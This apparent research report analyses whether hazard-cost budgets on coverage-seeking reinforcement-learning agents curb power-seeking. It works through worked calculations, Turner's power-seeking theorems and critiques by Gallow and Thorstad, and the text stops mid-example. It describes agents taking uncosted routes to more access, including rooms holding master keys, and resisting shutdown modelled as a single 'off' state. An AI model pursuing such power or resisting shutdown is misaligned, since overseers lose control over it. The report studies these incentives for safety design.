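# Do cost constraints stop coverage-seeking agents from expanding their power?

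## What are coverage seeking, cost constraints and power?

Coverage seeking is a way of training an artificial agent before it has a task. The agent earns reward for visiting as many different situations as it can, as evenly as it can. Designers who worry about hazards attach a cost to the ones they can name and limit the total cost the agent may incur. They usually attach no cost to gaining resources, access or influence. The exact definitions of coverage, cost and power partly determine whether the limit on hazards also affects how far the agent extends its power.

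### Coverage seeking

The definitions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions score well. Its standard model of the world is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. Earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

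A policy that runs for a while spends some share of its time in each state. That share is the state's occupancy, d(s), and the shares add up to 1. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, compute it with a discount factor γ, a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Other researchers take the plain average over a fixed number of steps. Either way, the evenness of the shares has a standard measure, the Shannon entropy:

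H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

State entropy is zero when the agent always stays in one state, and it reaches its maximum, log N, when the agent divides its time equally among all N states. With four rooms and logarithms to base 2, an equal split gives 2 bits. Spending 70% of the time in one room and 10% in each of the others gives about 1.36 bits.

Unlike an ordinary reward, entropy does not give each state a fixed value. In each round, the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues estimates the current occupancy, sets the reward for each state according to how much a little more time there would raise the entropy, trains a new policy on those rewards, and mixes that policy with the earlier ones. Rarely visited states therefore get the highest rewards, and a state's reward falls as the agent spends more time there.

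Hazan and colleagues wanted coverage-seeking agents as a way to find out what is possible in an environment that offers no reward signal. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, compare the process to an infant exploring its surroundings before it has any particular task. They also give two practical reasons for training such agents. If the later task is to reach a goal state that has not yet been chosen, starting from a policy that covers all states evenly gives the smallest worst-case regret (the shortfall against an agent that knew the goal all along). An agent that goes everywhere will also find a reward that only a few states offer, so the designer doesn't have to add intermediate rewards to guide it there. In their simulations, a humanoid body learned to crawl and stand up without being rewarded for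 either.

In those simulations, the designers decide which features of the world distinguish one state from another. For a simulated four-legged robot whose state had 29 dimensions, Mutti and colleagues maximized entropy over seven of them, the position and orientation of the torso. The choice of features matters for power because if they include a program's account balance or access rights, gaining more of either directly puts the program in a new state. But if they include only its location, money and access help only to the extent that they let it reach new locations.

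### Cost constraints

Mutti and colleagues kept danger out of their problem by assumption: they considered only worlds in which no policy can get the agent irrecoverably stuck. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, put danger back in. An agent that explores freely while running a power network, they point out, could cause a blackout. Their version of the problem, which they solve with an algorithm also called CEM, is

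maximize H(d), subject to: expected total cost ≤ b

where a cost function c(s) attaches a number to each hazardous state and b is the budget. An unlimited b gives back the unconstrained problem. Sometimes the budget has a physical meaning, as when b is the battery capacity of an electric vehicle. More often it is a figure that somebody chose. If every step in a hazardous state costs 1, a budget of 50 over 1,000 steps lets the agent spend 5% of its time in such states on average.

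When costs depend only on the state, the expected cost per step is Σ d(s)c(s), where c(s) is the cost of state s and d(s), its occupancy, is the share of time spent there. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) write their cost constraint in the same form in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, but with shares of state-action pairs. This form makes the problem much easier to think about, because entropy can have misleading local peaks as a function of the policy but not as a function of the occupancy. One can therefore look directly for the best division of time among those the world and the budget allow.

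A budget caps average cost, which is a weaker limit than capping the cost of each episode. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25. They describe a cap on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted approach in the field. A policy with 49 episodes that incur no cost and one that incurs a cost of 1,000 would pass, because its average is 20. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a planner can satisfy an expected-cost limit while permitting a few severe violations.

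A ban is a budget of zero. Costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists several rules between a loose average and a ban, such as a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or a separate cap at every step.

All of these rules assign zero cost by default. In one common formulation that Wachi and colleagues describe, the designer supplies a set of unsafe states; each step inside the set adds to the cost, and every other step adds zero. The benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) works the same way. Its velocity cost, for instance, is 1 if the robot exceeds the speed limit and 0 otherwise. An unlisted state therefore costs zero whether or not anyone has judged it harmless.

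*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrated this worry in 2016 with a robot that must move a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase on the way. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalize breaking it, but an objective that covers one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) says that explicitly penalizing every bad effect is impractical. Wang and colleagues class a missing hazard as a specification error, and add that meeting the cost condition doesn't prove that the condition covered every relevant harm.

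Tomilin and colleagues use five kinds of cost: for touching obstacles or entering hazard zones, for speeding, for rising too high, for letting a restricted limb touch the ground, and for leaving a permitted region. None of them penalizes acquiring resources, access or influence, which is understandable because a simulated robot on a flat arena has little to acquire. The cost for leaving a permitted region comes close, because it covers everything outside that region, including things the designer never thought of, and so limits the agent's reach in a way that a list of hazards does not.

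If the list is incomplete, the agent may have an uncosted route, which is a way to reach more states without adding to the measured cost.

### Three measures of power

In this literature, power means the ability to bring about many different outcomes. The simplest measure is the size of the reachable set, the number of states the agent can reach from its current state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the set of states that the agent can reach with positive probability after a given action.

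Without a time limit, picking up a key cannot enlarge the reachable set, because the agent could already reach everything behind the locked door by picking up the key and going in. The measure becomes useful once it has a time limit. Let R_n(s) be the set of states that an agent starting in state s can be in after n steps. Taking a key, a credential or a fuel supply is an unlocking action because it enlarges this set.

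Counting states ignores the difference between what the agent controls and what merely happens to it. Empowerment, a measure that dates from 2005, corrects for that. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it with a corkscrew: most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open. For n steps the formula is

E_n(s) = max I(A₁…A_n ; S_n | s)

A₁…A_n is the sequence of actions, S_n is the state that results, and the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the sequence. The symbol I stands for mutual information, here the entropy of the resulting state minus whatever entropy remains once one knows the actions. In a deterministic world nothing remains, since the actions settle the result. The maximum is then the largest entropy the resulting state can have, and the agent gets it by making every reachable state equally likely:

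E_n(s) = log |R_n(s)|

Without chance, each doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit of empowerment. This relationship can fail when chance affects outcomes. For example, a slot machine with one lever and eight equally likely results has eight reachable states but zero empowerment, because the player can't affect which result comes up.

State entropy describes where an agent goes, while empowerment describes where it could go. The two are easy to confuse, and in simple cases both equal the logarithm of a number of states. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction using a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A robot that maximizes potential empowerment, the control it could exert, climbs to the top, where every way down is open. A robot that maximizes effective empowerment, the control its policy actually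 exerts, takes different routes down. A coverage seeker has to keep moving around the hill, and the summit is worth no more to it than any other spot it has visited equally often, except as a way to get somewhere else.

The third measure asks how well the agent could do if somebody handed it a goal at random. Turner and colleagues call it POWER, in capitals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of ( V\*_R(s) − R(s) )

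Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and V\*_R(s) is the highest discounted total reward an agent starting in s could collect if R were its goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent can only collect that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can either stay put or move permanently to one other state, it gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. If it can choose among N states, all one step away, its POWER is N/(N + 1).

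POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the distribution rewards only a dead end, that dead end has the maximum possible POWER. Ji and colleagues prove that in small discrete worlds, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown task, as long as the possible rewards favour no particular direction. They also prove that this guarantee can fail completely in continuous worlds. The measures agree in simple deterministic examples but may not agree elsewhere.

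### What an agent can do and what it may do

A cost constraint limits which policies are acceptable without changing the environment. In the formulation of Wachi and colleagues, the constraint selects a subset of the possible policies and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. For example, a robot banned from entering the boiler room is still physically able to enter it.

All three measures describe what the agent is able to do. Salge and colleagues explicitly state that the maximum in their formula assumes an agent free to act, whatever its actual strategy. Adding a constraint therefore lowers none of the three. A ban can reduce a different measure, "feasible empowerment", which *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines as empowerment calculated only over action sequences that a budget allows.

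The definition of power can settle the question by accident. A ban that removes options reduces an agent's power if power means permitted options, but leaves its present power unchanged if power means ability. Because both results follow from the definitions, they don't show whether a constrained agent will go on to expand its power. To find that out, we have to measure power as ability and observe what the agent does to increase it. Ability is also the better measure for safety, because the agent keeps it if the constraint fails or somebody lifts it.

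### A building with 150 rooms

In this report's running example, an agent moves around a building with 100 open rooms. Forty are hazardous, and each step in one of them costs 1. The other 60 are harmless and cost nothing. The agent can also open a door to 50 more harmless rooms. The designer attached no cost to the door or anything behind it, so the door is an uncosted route, and opening it is an unlocking action.

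The states are the rooms, and the agent's reward is the entropy of its occupancy over them. The agent can divide its time among the accessible rooms in any proportion. This assumption ignores travel between rooms, so it excludes the case where the agent must pass through a hazardous room to reach the door.

The table compares an agent confined to the 100 open rooms with one that can enter all 150, assuming each can move to any accessible room in one step.

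| Measure | 100 rooms | 150 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable set (one step) | 100 | 150 |
| Empowerment (one step) | 6.64 bits | 7.23 bits |
| POWER (random rewards between 0 and 1) | 0.990 | 0.993 |

All three measures rise, but the reachable set grows by half while POWER, already close to its ceiling of 1, barely increases. Banning the hazardous rooms would not change any figure in the table. With the door shut, the agent would still be able to enter 100 rooms but would be allowed to enter only 60.

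### Persistence, redirection and suppression

"Cost constraints don't stop agents from seeking power" can mean several things, and readers can easily confuse evidence for one meaning with evidence for another. For each, the relevant comparison is between a constrained agent and the same agent without the constraint.

Suppose an unconstrained agent in a warehouse expands its power by collecting four access badges. The designer then adds a cost for collisions. If the agent still collects four badges, the result is persistence. If it collects six, the result is redirection, because the constraint has shifted effort from other activities to gaining access. If it collects one, the result is suppression, even though the agent has not stopped completely.

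Observing only the constrained agent doesn't show how the constraint changed its behavior, because an agent that takes badges under a constraint might have taken more or fewer without it. Showing that a constrained agent still gains power refutes only the claim that the constraint stops it from doing so completely. Showing that the constraint redirects the agent also requires a run without the constraint, in the same world and with the same objective.

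Whether a constraint appears to limit an agent's power can also depend on the measure. In the building, one could record whether the agent opens the door, what share of its time it spends behind it, or how much entropy it would lose if the door were locked. An agent with the constraint and one without it may both open the door, and so have the same reachable set, but spend very different shares of their time behind it. The constraint would then have a large effect on the second measure and none on the first.

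## Why would a coverage seeker expand its power in the first place?

### What opening a door is worth

If hazards carry no cost, a coverage seeker in the building with 100 open rooms does best by spending 1% of its time in each. Its state entropy is then log 100, or 6.64 bits. With the door open, it can divide its time among 150 rooms and get log 150, or 7.23 bits. Opening the door is therefore worth up to 0.58 bits, although nothing in the agent's objective mentions doors. For an agent that can reach N states and unlocks M more, the largest possible gain is

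log(N + M) − log N = log((N + M)/N)

The agent gets all of this only if it can split its time evenly between old and new states, and traveling between them may prevent that.

The gain from more access depends on how much the agent already has. Adding 50 rooms to the 150 would raise the maximum by 0.42 bits, but adding 50 to 10,000 would raise it by only 0.007. More access always raises the maximum, but an agent that already has a lot has little reason to accept trouble or risk for a fixed amount more.

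A second calculation shows why the agent will use the new rooms once it can enter them. The derivative of −d(s) log d(s) is −log d(s), minus a constant. The constant is the same for every state, so it cancels when the agent moves a little time from one state to another, leaving −log d(s) as the marginal value of time in state s. This is 6.6 bits for a room that gets 1% of the agent's time and 13.3 bits for one that gets 0.01%. It grows without limit as d(s) approaches zero, so the first moments in an unvisited room are worth more, per unit of time, than any time in a familiar one. Under the best policy, the agent spends a third of its time behind the door. If it spends only 1% of its time there, spread evenly across the new rooms, it gets 0.07 bits, or 12% of the full gain.

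There is a limit to what the agent would give up to open the lock, even though the marginal value is unlimited. Suppose the agent has to stand in one of the old rooms while it picks the lock. This makes its occupancy less even, and unlocking stops being worthwhile when it takes more than about 17% of the agent's total time. In a run of 1,000 steps, a lock that takes 150 steps is worth picking and one that takes 300 is not. In a run of 10,000 steps, the 300-step lock takes only 3% of the time and is well worth picking. Long horizons therefore favour unlocking, because the agent picks the lock once and has the rooms for the rest of the run.

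All of this describes the best policy, but a learning algorithm still has to discover that the rooms exist. It can't reward time in states that none of its attempts has reached, so if the agent never opens the door while learning, the value of the rooms behind it has no effect on what it learns.

### Agents that look for food so that they can keep moving

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, built agents that gather a resource without any reward for having it. They propose a "maximum occupancy principle": the goal of behaviour is to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible, and food or money matters only as a means to that. The value of a state s is

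V(s) = expected sum over t of γᵗ [ α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t) ]

H(A | s_t) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t, and H(S′ | s_t, a_t) is the entropy of the next state after that action. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts, and γ discounts the future. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this is the only measure that meets a few conditions, chiefly that a rarer path adds more occupancy and that a path's occupancy is the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

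Path entropy is related to state entropy, but one can be high when the other is low. Path entropy adds up the unpredictability of each step, while state entropy depends only on the total time spent in each state. An agent that repeatedly walks through 100 rooms in a fixed order has the highest possible state entropy, but if the building is deterministic, it has no path entropy, because every step is certain in advance. An agent that wanders at random around one corner of a room has high path entropy and low state entropy.

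An agent that gets stuck scores poorly on both measures. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use the standard term "absorbing" for a state the agent can never leave, such as death. An absorbing state offers only one action forever, so the agent earns nothing there. An agent that always has nine equally good actions earns ln 9, about 2.2, at every step, which adds up to about 220 with γ = 0.99. When β is zero and α is 1, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the discounted value of where it leads, so a gap of 220 makes the chance of a fatal move negligible. The agent can therefore become quite predictable near danger, even though it is designed for variety.

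The main experiment took place in a grid of four rooms, each with a food source in one corner. The agent had nine moves, including standing still. Every step used one unit of energy, food restored some, and an agent that ran out could never move again. In the runs the researchers mapped in detail, each visit to food restored 10 units, the agent could store at most 100, and an episode lasted 50,000 steps.

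The researchers compared three agents in this world. The occupancy agent maximized path entropy. The reward seeker maximized food but took some random actions. The researchers tuned the amount of randomness so that the reward seeker survived as long as the occupancy agent. The random walker chose among the available moves with equal probability.

The occupancy agent got no reward for food, but it stored energy and used it to travel far. It entered all four rooms and, except when the food sources gave very little, visited every location in the grid. When it was low on energy, it headed for food with almost no variation in its route, and it left once it had enough. The reward seeker, whose objective was food, stayed near one food source most of the time and on average visited only part of the grid. The random walker died before it had covered much ground.

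These runs are good evidence that a drive for variety can produce resource-seeking, but weaker evidence about coverage seekers. The researchers set β to zero, so only the entropy of the agent's choices counted, and its wide coverage of the grid was a by-product. A state-entropy seeker would have a more direct reason to visit every room, but the researchers didn't test one here. Because the reservoir was capped, the experiment also can't show whether the agent would have built up a larger store.

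In another world, the agent was a mouse that shared a grid with a cat and a single food source. The mouse often teased the cat, then led it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a comparison agent rewarded for being alive went clockwise in up to 90% of its rotations. Luring the cat away is a small example of influence over another agent, and the mouse had no reward for influence either. A simulated four-legged robot that had to learn its policy behaved similarly. When it started far from food, it walked straight to it and made random excursions only after it had eaten.

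Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also found that a small change in the objective removes the effect. The changed objective scores how close the agent's choices come to a uniform choice among the available actions, instead of scoring the entropy of those choices directly. An agent with two actions can then score as high as one with nine, so it has no preference for places with more options. Its best policy is a random walk that does nothing to avoid absorbing states. State entropy likewise creates an incentive to expand because it counts states in absolute terms. If it were divided by its current maximum, the agent would get the same perfect score for covering 100 rooms evenly as for covering 150, and would have no reason to open the door.

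### Lasting access and hoarded stocks

If its state description records wealth, a coverage seeker has to spend time poor as well as rich. Take an agent whose state is its balance, which can be anything from 0 to 9 coins. Entropy is highest when the agent spends a tenth of its time at each balance, so it averages 4.5 coins and has none for a tenth of the time. An agent with an ordinary reward for coins would reach 9 and stay there.

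Opening a door creates no such conflict, because the agent can return to the old rooms without losing access to the new ones. If the state description records only which room the agent is in, the agent never has a reason to shut the door again. A coverage seeker therefore favours gaining lasting access over keeping a stock full.

A coverage-seeking agent gains little from access to more rooms unless that access lasts. Suppose a ten-room corridor moves the agent forward one room per step and traps it in the last room. Over 1,000 steps, the agent spends nine steps in the first nine rooms and 991 in the tenth, for an entropy of 0.10 bits. A loop of just three rooms that it can go around indefinitely gives 1.58 bits.

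If the state includes whether the door is open, there are 100 states with the door shut (assuming the agent is always outside when it shuts the door) and 150 with it open, so the best policy keeps the door shut 40% of the time. An agent like this regularly gives up its access, but only if it keeps a way to reopen the door, such as a key it can always find again.

The comparison with hoarding is less reassuring than the ten-balance example suggests, because the time a coverage seeker spends wealthy depends on how the designer divides wealth into states. If the ceiling is a million coins and the state description counts every coin, an agent that splits its time evenly among the states has more than 100,000 coins for 90% of the run. With the same ceiling and objective, but a description that records only the number of digits in the balance, the agent spends as much time with a one-digit balance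 as with a six-digit one.

A stock can also be useful as a means, as food was in the four rooms. If the farthest room takes a full tank to reach, an agent that covers all the rooms has to fill its tank, even if fuel is not part of its state. It may accumulate a great deal of fuel, though it has no reason to keep it once the trip is over. Occupancy is often averaged over many runs, so a policy can satisfy the average by staying rich throughout some runs and poor throughout others. The average then doesn't protect people who are present during a rich run.

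### What the objective leaves out

The choice of objective can also affect other creatures. In another experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the agent shared a space with a randomly moving pet and could use a lever to open or close a fence that restricted only the pet. When the entropy of the next state had no weight (β = 0), the lever mattered to the agent only as one more available action. The agent left the fence open about half the time, and the pet stayed mostly in the area where it had started. When state entropy counted as much as action entropy, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time, because a freely roaming pet made the next state less predictable.

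The researchers describe the second agent as more altruistic. But it freed the pet because that made the pet unpredictable, and neither agent's objective included the pet's interests. Whether such an agent confines or frees others depends on which features its objective includes and how heavily each is weighted.

Even the agent's survival depends on how the model describes death. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the occupancy agents avoid death only because their designers modelled it as a single state with no entropy. In a more physically realistic model, dying breaks down the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and its matter spreads into more disordered configurations. Kiefer writes that death "ought to be attractive" to an entropy maximizer unless the model separates the agent from its environment beforehand.

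The objection also applies to state entropy. A coverage seeker will avoid destruction if "dead" is a single state, because it would spend the rest of its time there. But if the state description keeps tracking the many positions of the wreckage, destruction may look like a new region to explore. Whether a coverage seeker resists shutdown therefore depends on how its states are modelled, and the usual choice, a single state for "off", does make it resist.

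### A theorem about most goals

Coverage is only one objective, and Turner and colleagues wanted to know how often power is useful across all the goals a designer might set. They take a reward function and shuffle it, so that the same rewards go to different states. For example, an agent might reach a fork where the left path leads to one room, in which it must stay, and the right path leads to two rooms, either of which it can settle in. If an assignment of rewards makes left the better choice, swapping the left room's reward with that of a room on the right, always the same one, makes right the better choice. Each assignment that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so those favouring left can never be the majority. With three different rewards, right is better in four of the six shuffles.

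The general theorem replaces the single room with a set of options. If the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, then going to the larger side is optimal for at least as many shuffles of any reward function as going to the smaller one. A related theorem shows that agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future tend to end up in whichever part of the world has more places to settle. Designers usually model shutdown as a single state with no way out, so the best policy for most reward functions avoids it.

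Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They proved their theorems for optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and they state that the results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They also describe a small world in which seeking power is not optimal for most goals. One route leads to a state whose POWER, the average success at randomly drawn goals, is 3/4. The other leads to a state where it is 2/3, but is optimal for two thirds of the goals. This is possible because, in an average, a large advantage on a minority of goals can outweigh a small disadvantage on the rest.

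These theorems don't directly apply to coverage seekers, for two reasons. The first is that they assume each state's reward stays fixed. Alternating between two such states is never strictly better than staying in the better one, so Turner and colleagues leave alternation out of their count of options. But a coverage seeker's best policy consists of this kind of movement.

The other reason is that shuffling the states doesn't change entropy, which depends on how evenly the agent spreads its time and not on which state gets which share. A claim about most shuffles of an objective is empty when every shuffle gives the same objective.

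One has to work out the coverage seeker's choice directly, and at the fork this gives a firmer answer than the theorem does. The left path yields no entropy and the right path yields up to one bit, so a coverage seeker always goes right. A designer can reverse this choice by changing which features make up a state. If the room on the left contained a clock and the state recorded its time, the left path would offer more states than the right.

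### What the critics say

Philosophers have questioned how much theorems of this kind show. In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) uses decision theory to examine the claim that a wide range of goals call for the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random, so that between any two options it is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more options or a sequence of choices, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping desires, on the grounds that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.) Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

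The bias towards later choices is the closest to a coverage seeker's interest in options that lead to further options. In Gallow's example, Sia, an agent with random desires, can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Taking today's prize is right only if Sia prefers it to all the later ones, so Sia will probably wait. The same bias can also endanger the agent. If Sia can either choose a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives, it will probably play, because playing leads to more choices.

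A coverage seeker would behave differently in that game, because it values further choices only if they lead to further states. Another turn with the gun would lead to no new states, and death would leave it in one state for the rest of its time.

Gallow distinguishes between whether an agent would benefit from having something and whether it is rational for the agent to pursue it. Most people would benefit from being a billionaire, but few try to become one because of the effort and the risk of failure. Similarly, the agent in the building would always benefit from access to the locked rooms, but picking the lock is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 17% of the agent's time.

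Gallow also argues that real agents may care how they get what they want, so an agent devoted to calculating the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its work to seize resources. This point has less force for a coverage seeker. Many formal models rule out such preferences because their states don't record which act the agent chose, and for a coverage seeker that simplification is accurate. If the state description doesn't record how the agent reached a state, the agent can't prefer one way of getting there over another.

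Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes a different argument, that artificial agents will permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown fall far short of disempowering humanity, and that someone who moves from one to the other has changed the premise. A similar limit applies to the entropy calculation. A gain of 0.58 bits from a door shows the direction of the agent's incentive, but not whether the agent would take over the building for that gain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about the strength of power-seeking, which they illustrate with nation-states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A pure coverage seeker gives that welfare no weight, so only the falling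 value of covering additional states or the effort of reaching them could hold it back.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat the reward function as though nobody had chosen it. Designers choose rewards with some care, and the number of bad rewards they could have chosen doesn't show that they will choose one. Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that designers try to specify a good reward, but suggest that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. State entropy supports their view, because researchers chose it deliberately, for thorough exploration, and it still rewards unlocking. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments of this type need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The lack of one is a serious problem for goals in general but not for coverage, because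 promoting coverage means raising a number that one can calculate.

Another criticism is that the theorems apply only to optimal agents, and real agents are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends them to a wide range of decision-making procedures that are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing their parameters can point them at different outcomes. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead an agent to seek it. Thorstad argues that a related conjecture, that large-scale reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies for most reward functions, goes well beyond what anyone has proved and needs its own argument. Neither position settles what a trained coverage seeker will do, because Turner's extension still compares many possible targets and training is still imperfect.

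Thorstad's most useful challenge for coverage seekers is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep states are equivalent, but then counting states no longer predicts behaviour, and the argument about shutdown fails too. Or they could accept that agents would enter Dreamland, in which case it gives designers an easy remedy.

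The second answer is correct for a coverage seeker, as long as its state description treats the sheep states as different. Suppose Dreamland has 10,000 states and the agent's run has a fixed length. The agent's best policy is to spend about 1.5% of the run in the building and then go to Dreamland for good. It would still open the door before leaving if that were easy, because an unvisited room always has marginal value. But with Dreamland available, the new rooms add only 0.007 bits, and the most time the agent would spend on the lock falls from 17% of the run to about 0.2%.

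## What does a cost constraint change in the agent's best policy?

An agent that has to stay out of hazardous rooms must spend that time somewhere else. In the building, some of it goes to the 50 rooms behind the door, because time there doesn't count toward the cost limit. A short calculation shows how much of the time goes there and when a constraint makes the agent open a door it would otherwise leave shut.

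### The derivation

Suppose, as before, that the agent can divide its time among the rooms in any proportion. It wants the occupancy d with the highest entropy, but the expected cost, Σ d(s)c(s), must not exceed the budget b, and the shares must add up to 1. Lagrange's method turns both conditions into charges. It sets a price λ for each unit of cost above the budget and a price μ for any departure of the total from 1, and subtracts both charges from the entropy:

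L = −Σ d(s) log d(s) − λ( Σ d(s)c(s) − b ) − μ( Σ d(s) − 1 )

At the best division of time, moving a little time into or out of a room can't raise L, so the derivative with respect to each d(s) is zero:

−log d(s) − 1 − λc(s) − μ = 0

The 1 and the μ are the same for every state and can't make the agent prefer one room to another. Without them, what the agent gets for a little more time in state s is

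−log d(s) − λc(s)

and it behaves as if this were its reward. The first term is the marginal value of time in a state, and the second is a charge for hazards. Solving for d(s) gives

d(s) = exp(−λc(s)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−λc(s)) over all states. Every state with zero cost gets the same share, 1/Z. A state with a cost of 1 gets e^(−λ) times as much. Time that the agent withdraws from hazards therefore goes in equal parts to all the uncosted states, whether the state is a broom cupboard or the room where somebody keeps the master keys.

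The penalty λ is never negative, and it is zero if the best unconstrained policy already keeps within the budget. Yang and Spaan adjust λ until λ times the overspend is zero, so either the agent uses its whole budget or the budget makes no difference to it. The penalty also equals the entropy the agent would gain per unit of extra budget. As the budget shrinks towards zero, λ grows without limit, because the first moments in an unvisited hazardous room are worth more than any fixed penalty. A ban is the limiting case, in which the agent spends no time in the hazardous rooms.

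*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy, so only one division of time is best. If two different divisions tied for the highest entropy, a mixture of them would have higher entropy than either.

The "as if" reward also appears outside this example. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a constrained problem with a strictly convex entropy-like term is equivalent to an unconstrained one with a modified reward. In *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Chen and Fan (2021) let the designer set a maximum and minimum for the time spent in each state. A binding maximum lowers the reward in that state, and a binding minimum raises it. They treat an overall cost limit as a special case of these constraints.

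### The building under a budget and under a ban

The figures for the building are this report's own calculation. They use natural logarithms, which measure entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the open door's value without a constraint, 0.58 bits, is 0.405 nats.

With a 10% hazard budget and the door open, the agent gives each of the 40 hazardous rooms 0.25% of its time. It divides the other 90% equally among the 110 harmless rooms, 50 of which are behind the door, so each gets 0.82%. Under a ban on hazardous rooms, it divides all its time among the same 110 harmless rooms.

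| | No constraint | 10% hazard budget | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the 40 hazardous rooms | 26.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Time in the 60 harmless open rooms | 40.0% | 49.1% | 54.5% |
| Time in the 50 rooms behind the door | 33.3% | 40.9% | 45.5% |
| Entropy, door open (nats) | 5.011 | 4.924 | 4.700 |
| Entropy, door shut (nats) | 4.605 | 4.379 | 4.094 |
| Gain from opening, before rounding (nats) | 0.405 | 0.546 | 0.606 |

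If opening the door takes no time, the agent opens it in all three cases. The constraint leaves the agent's reachable set unchanged (persistence) but raises the share of time it spends behind the door from a third to almost half (redirection).

The constraint doesn't make the agent favor the new rooms over the harmless rooms in front of the door. The ban frees the 26.7 percentage points of its time that the agent would have spent in hazardous rooms. Of these, 12.1 go to the rooms behind the door and 14.5 to the harmless rooms in front of it, in proportion to the number of rooms in each group. The door is worth more under the ban because the agent has fewer other rooms to visit. With the door open, the agent under the ban reaches a higher entropy (4.700) than the unconstrained agent does with the door shut (4.605), so the new rooms more than make up for the loss of the hazardous ones.

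For any budget up to 26.7%, the gain from opening is

(1 − b) × log(110/60)

so it rises steadily as the designer tightens the budget. Opening the door also makes the budget easier to live with. At 10%, the price λ is 1.79 with the door shut and 1.19 with it open. If the budget is between 26.7% and 40%, it restricts the agent only while the door is shut. Once the agent has all 150 rooms, it spends so little of its time in hazards that the limit stops mattering.

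At the 10% budget with the door open, every room gives the agent the same reward. A harmless room gives −log 0.0082, or 4.81, and a hazardous room gives 5.99 minus a penalty of 1.19, which is also 4.81 before rounding. The agent therefore has no reason to move time from one room to another. But if somebody fixed the rewards at these values and trained a new agent on them, that agent would have no reason to spread its time either, since staying in one harmless room forever would score just as well. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that in general no fixed reward reproduces the behaviour of an entropy maximizer.

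### When opening the door takes time

If opening the door takes no time, the agent opens it with or without the constraint, which only changes how much the agent gains. If the door is locked, the constraint can change whether the agent opens it. Without a constraint, the lock is worth picking only if that takes no more than about 17% of the run. If the agent can pick the lock from a harmless room, the limit rises to about 22% under the 10% budget and 25% under a ban on entering hazardous rooms. In a 1,000-step run, an agent under the ban would therefore pick a 200-step lock that an unconstrained agent would leave alone.

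Now suppose the door stays open only if the agent spends a fifth of each episode at a control panel. The panel stands in an alcove, which has zero cost and counts as a 101st open place. Spending that much time there lowers entropy, because 20% is far more than one place would get if the agent divided its time evenly.

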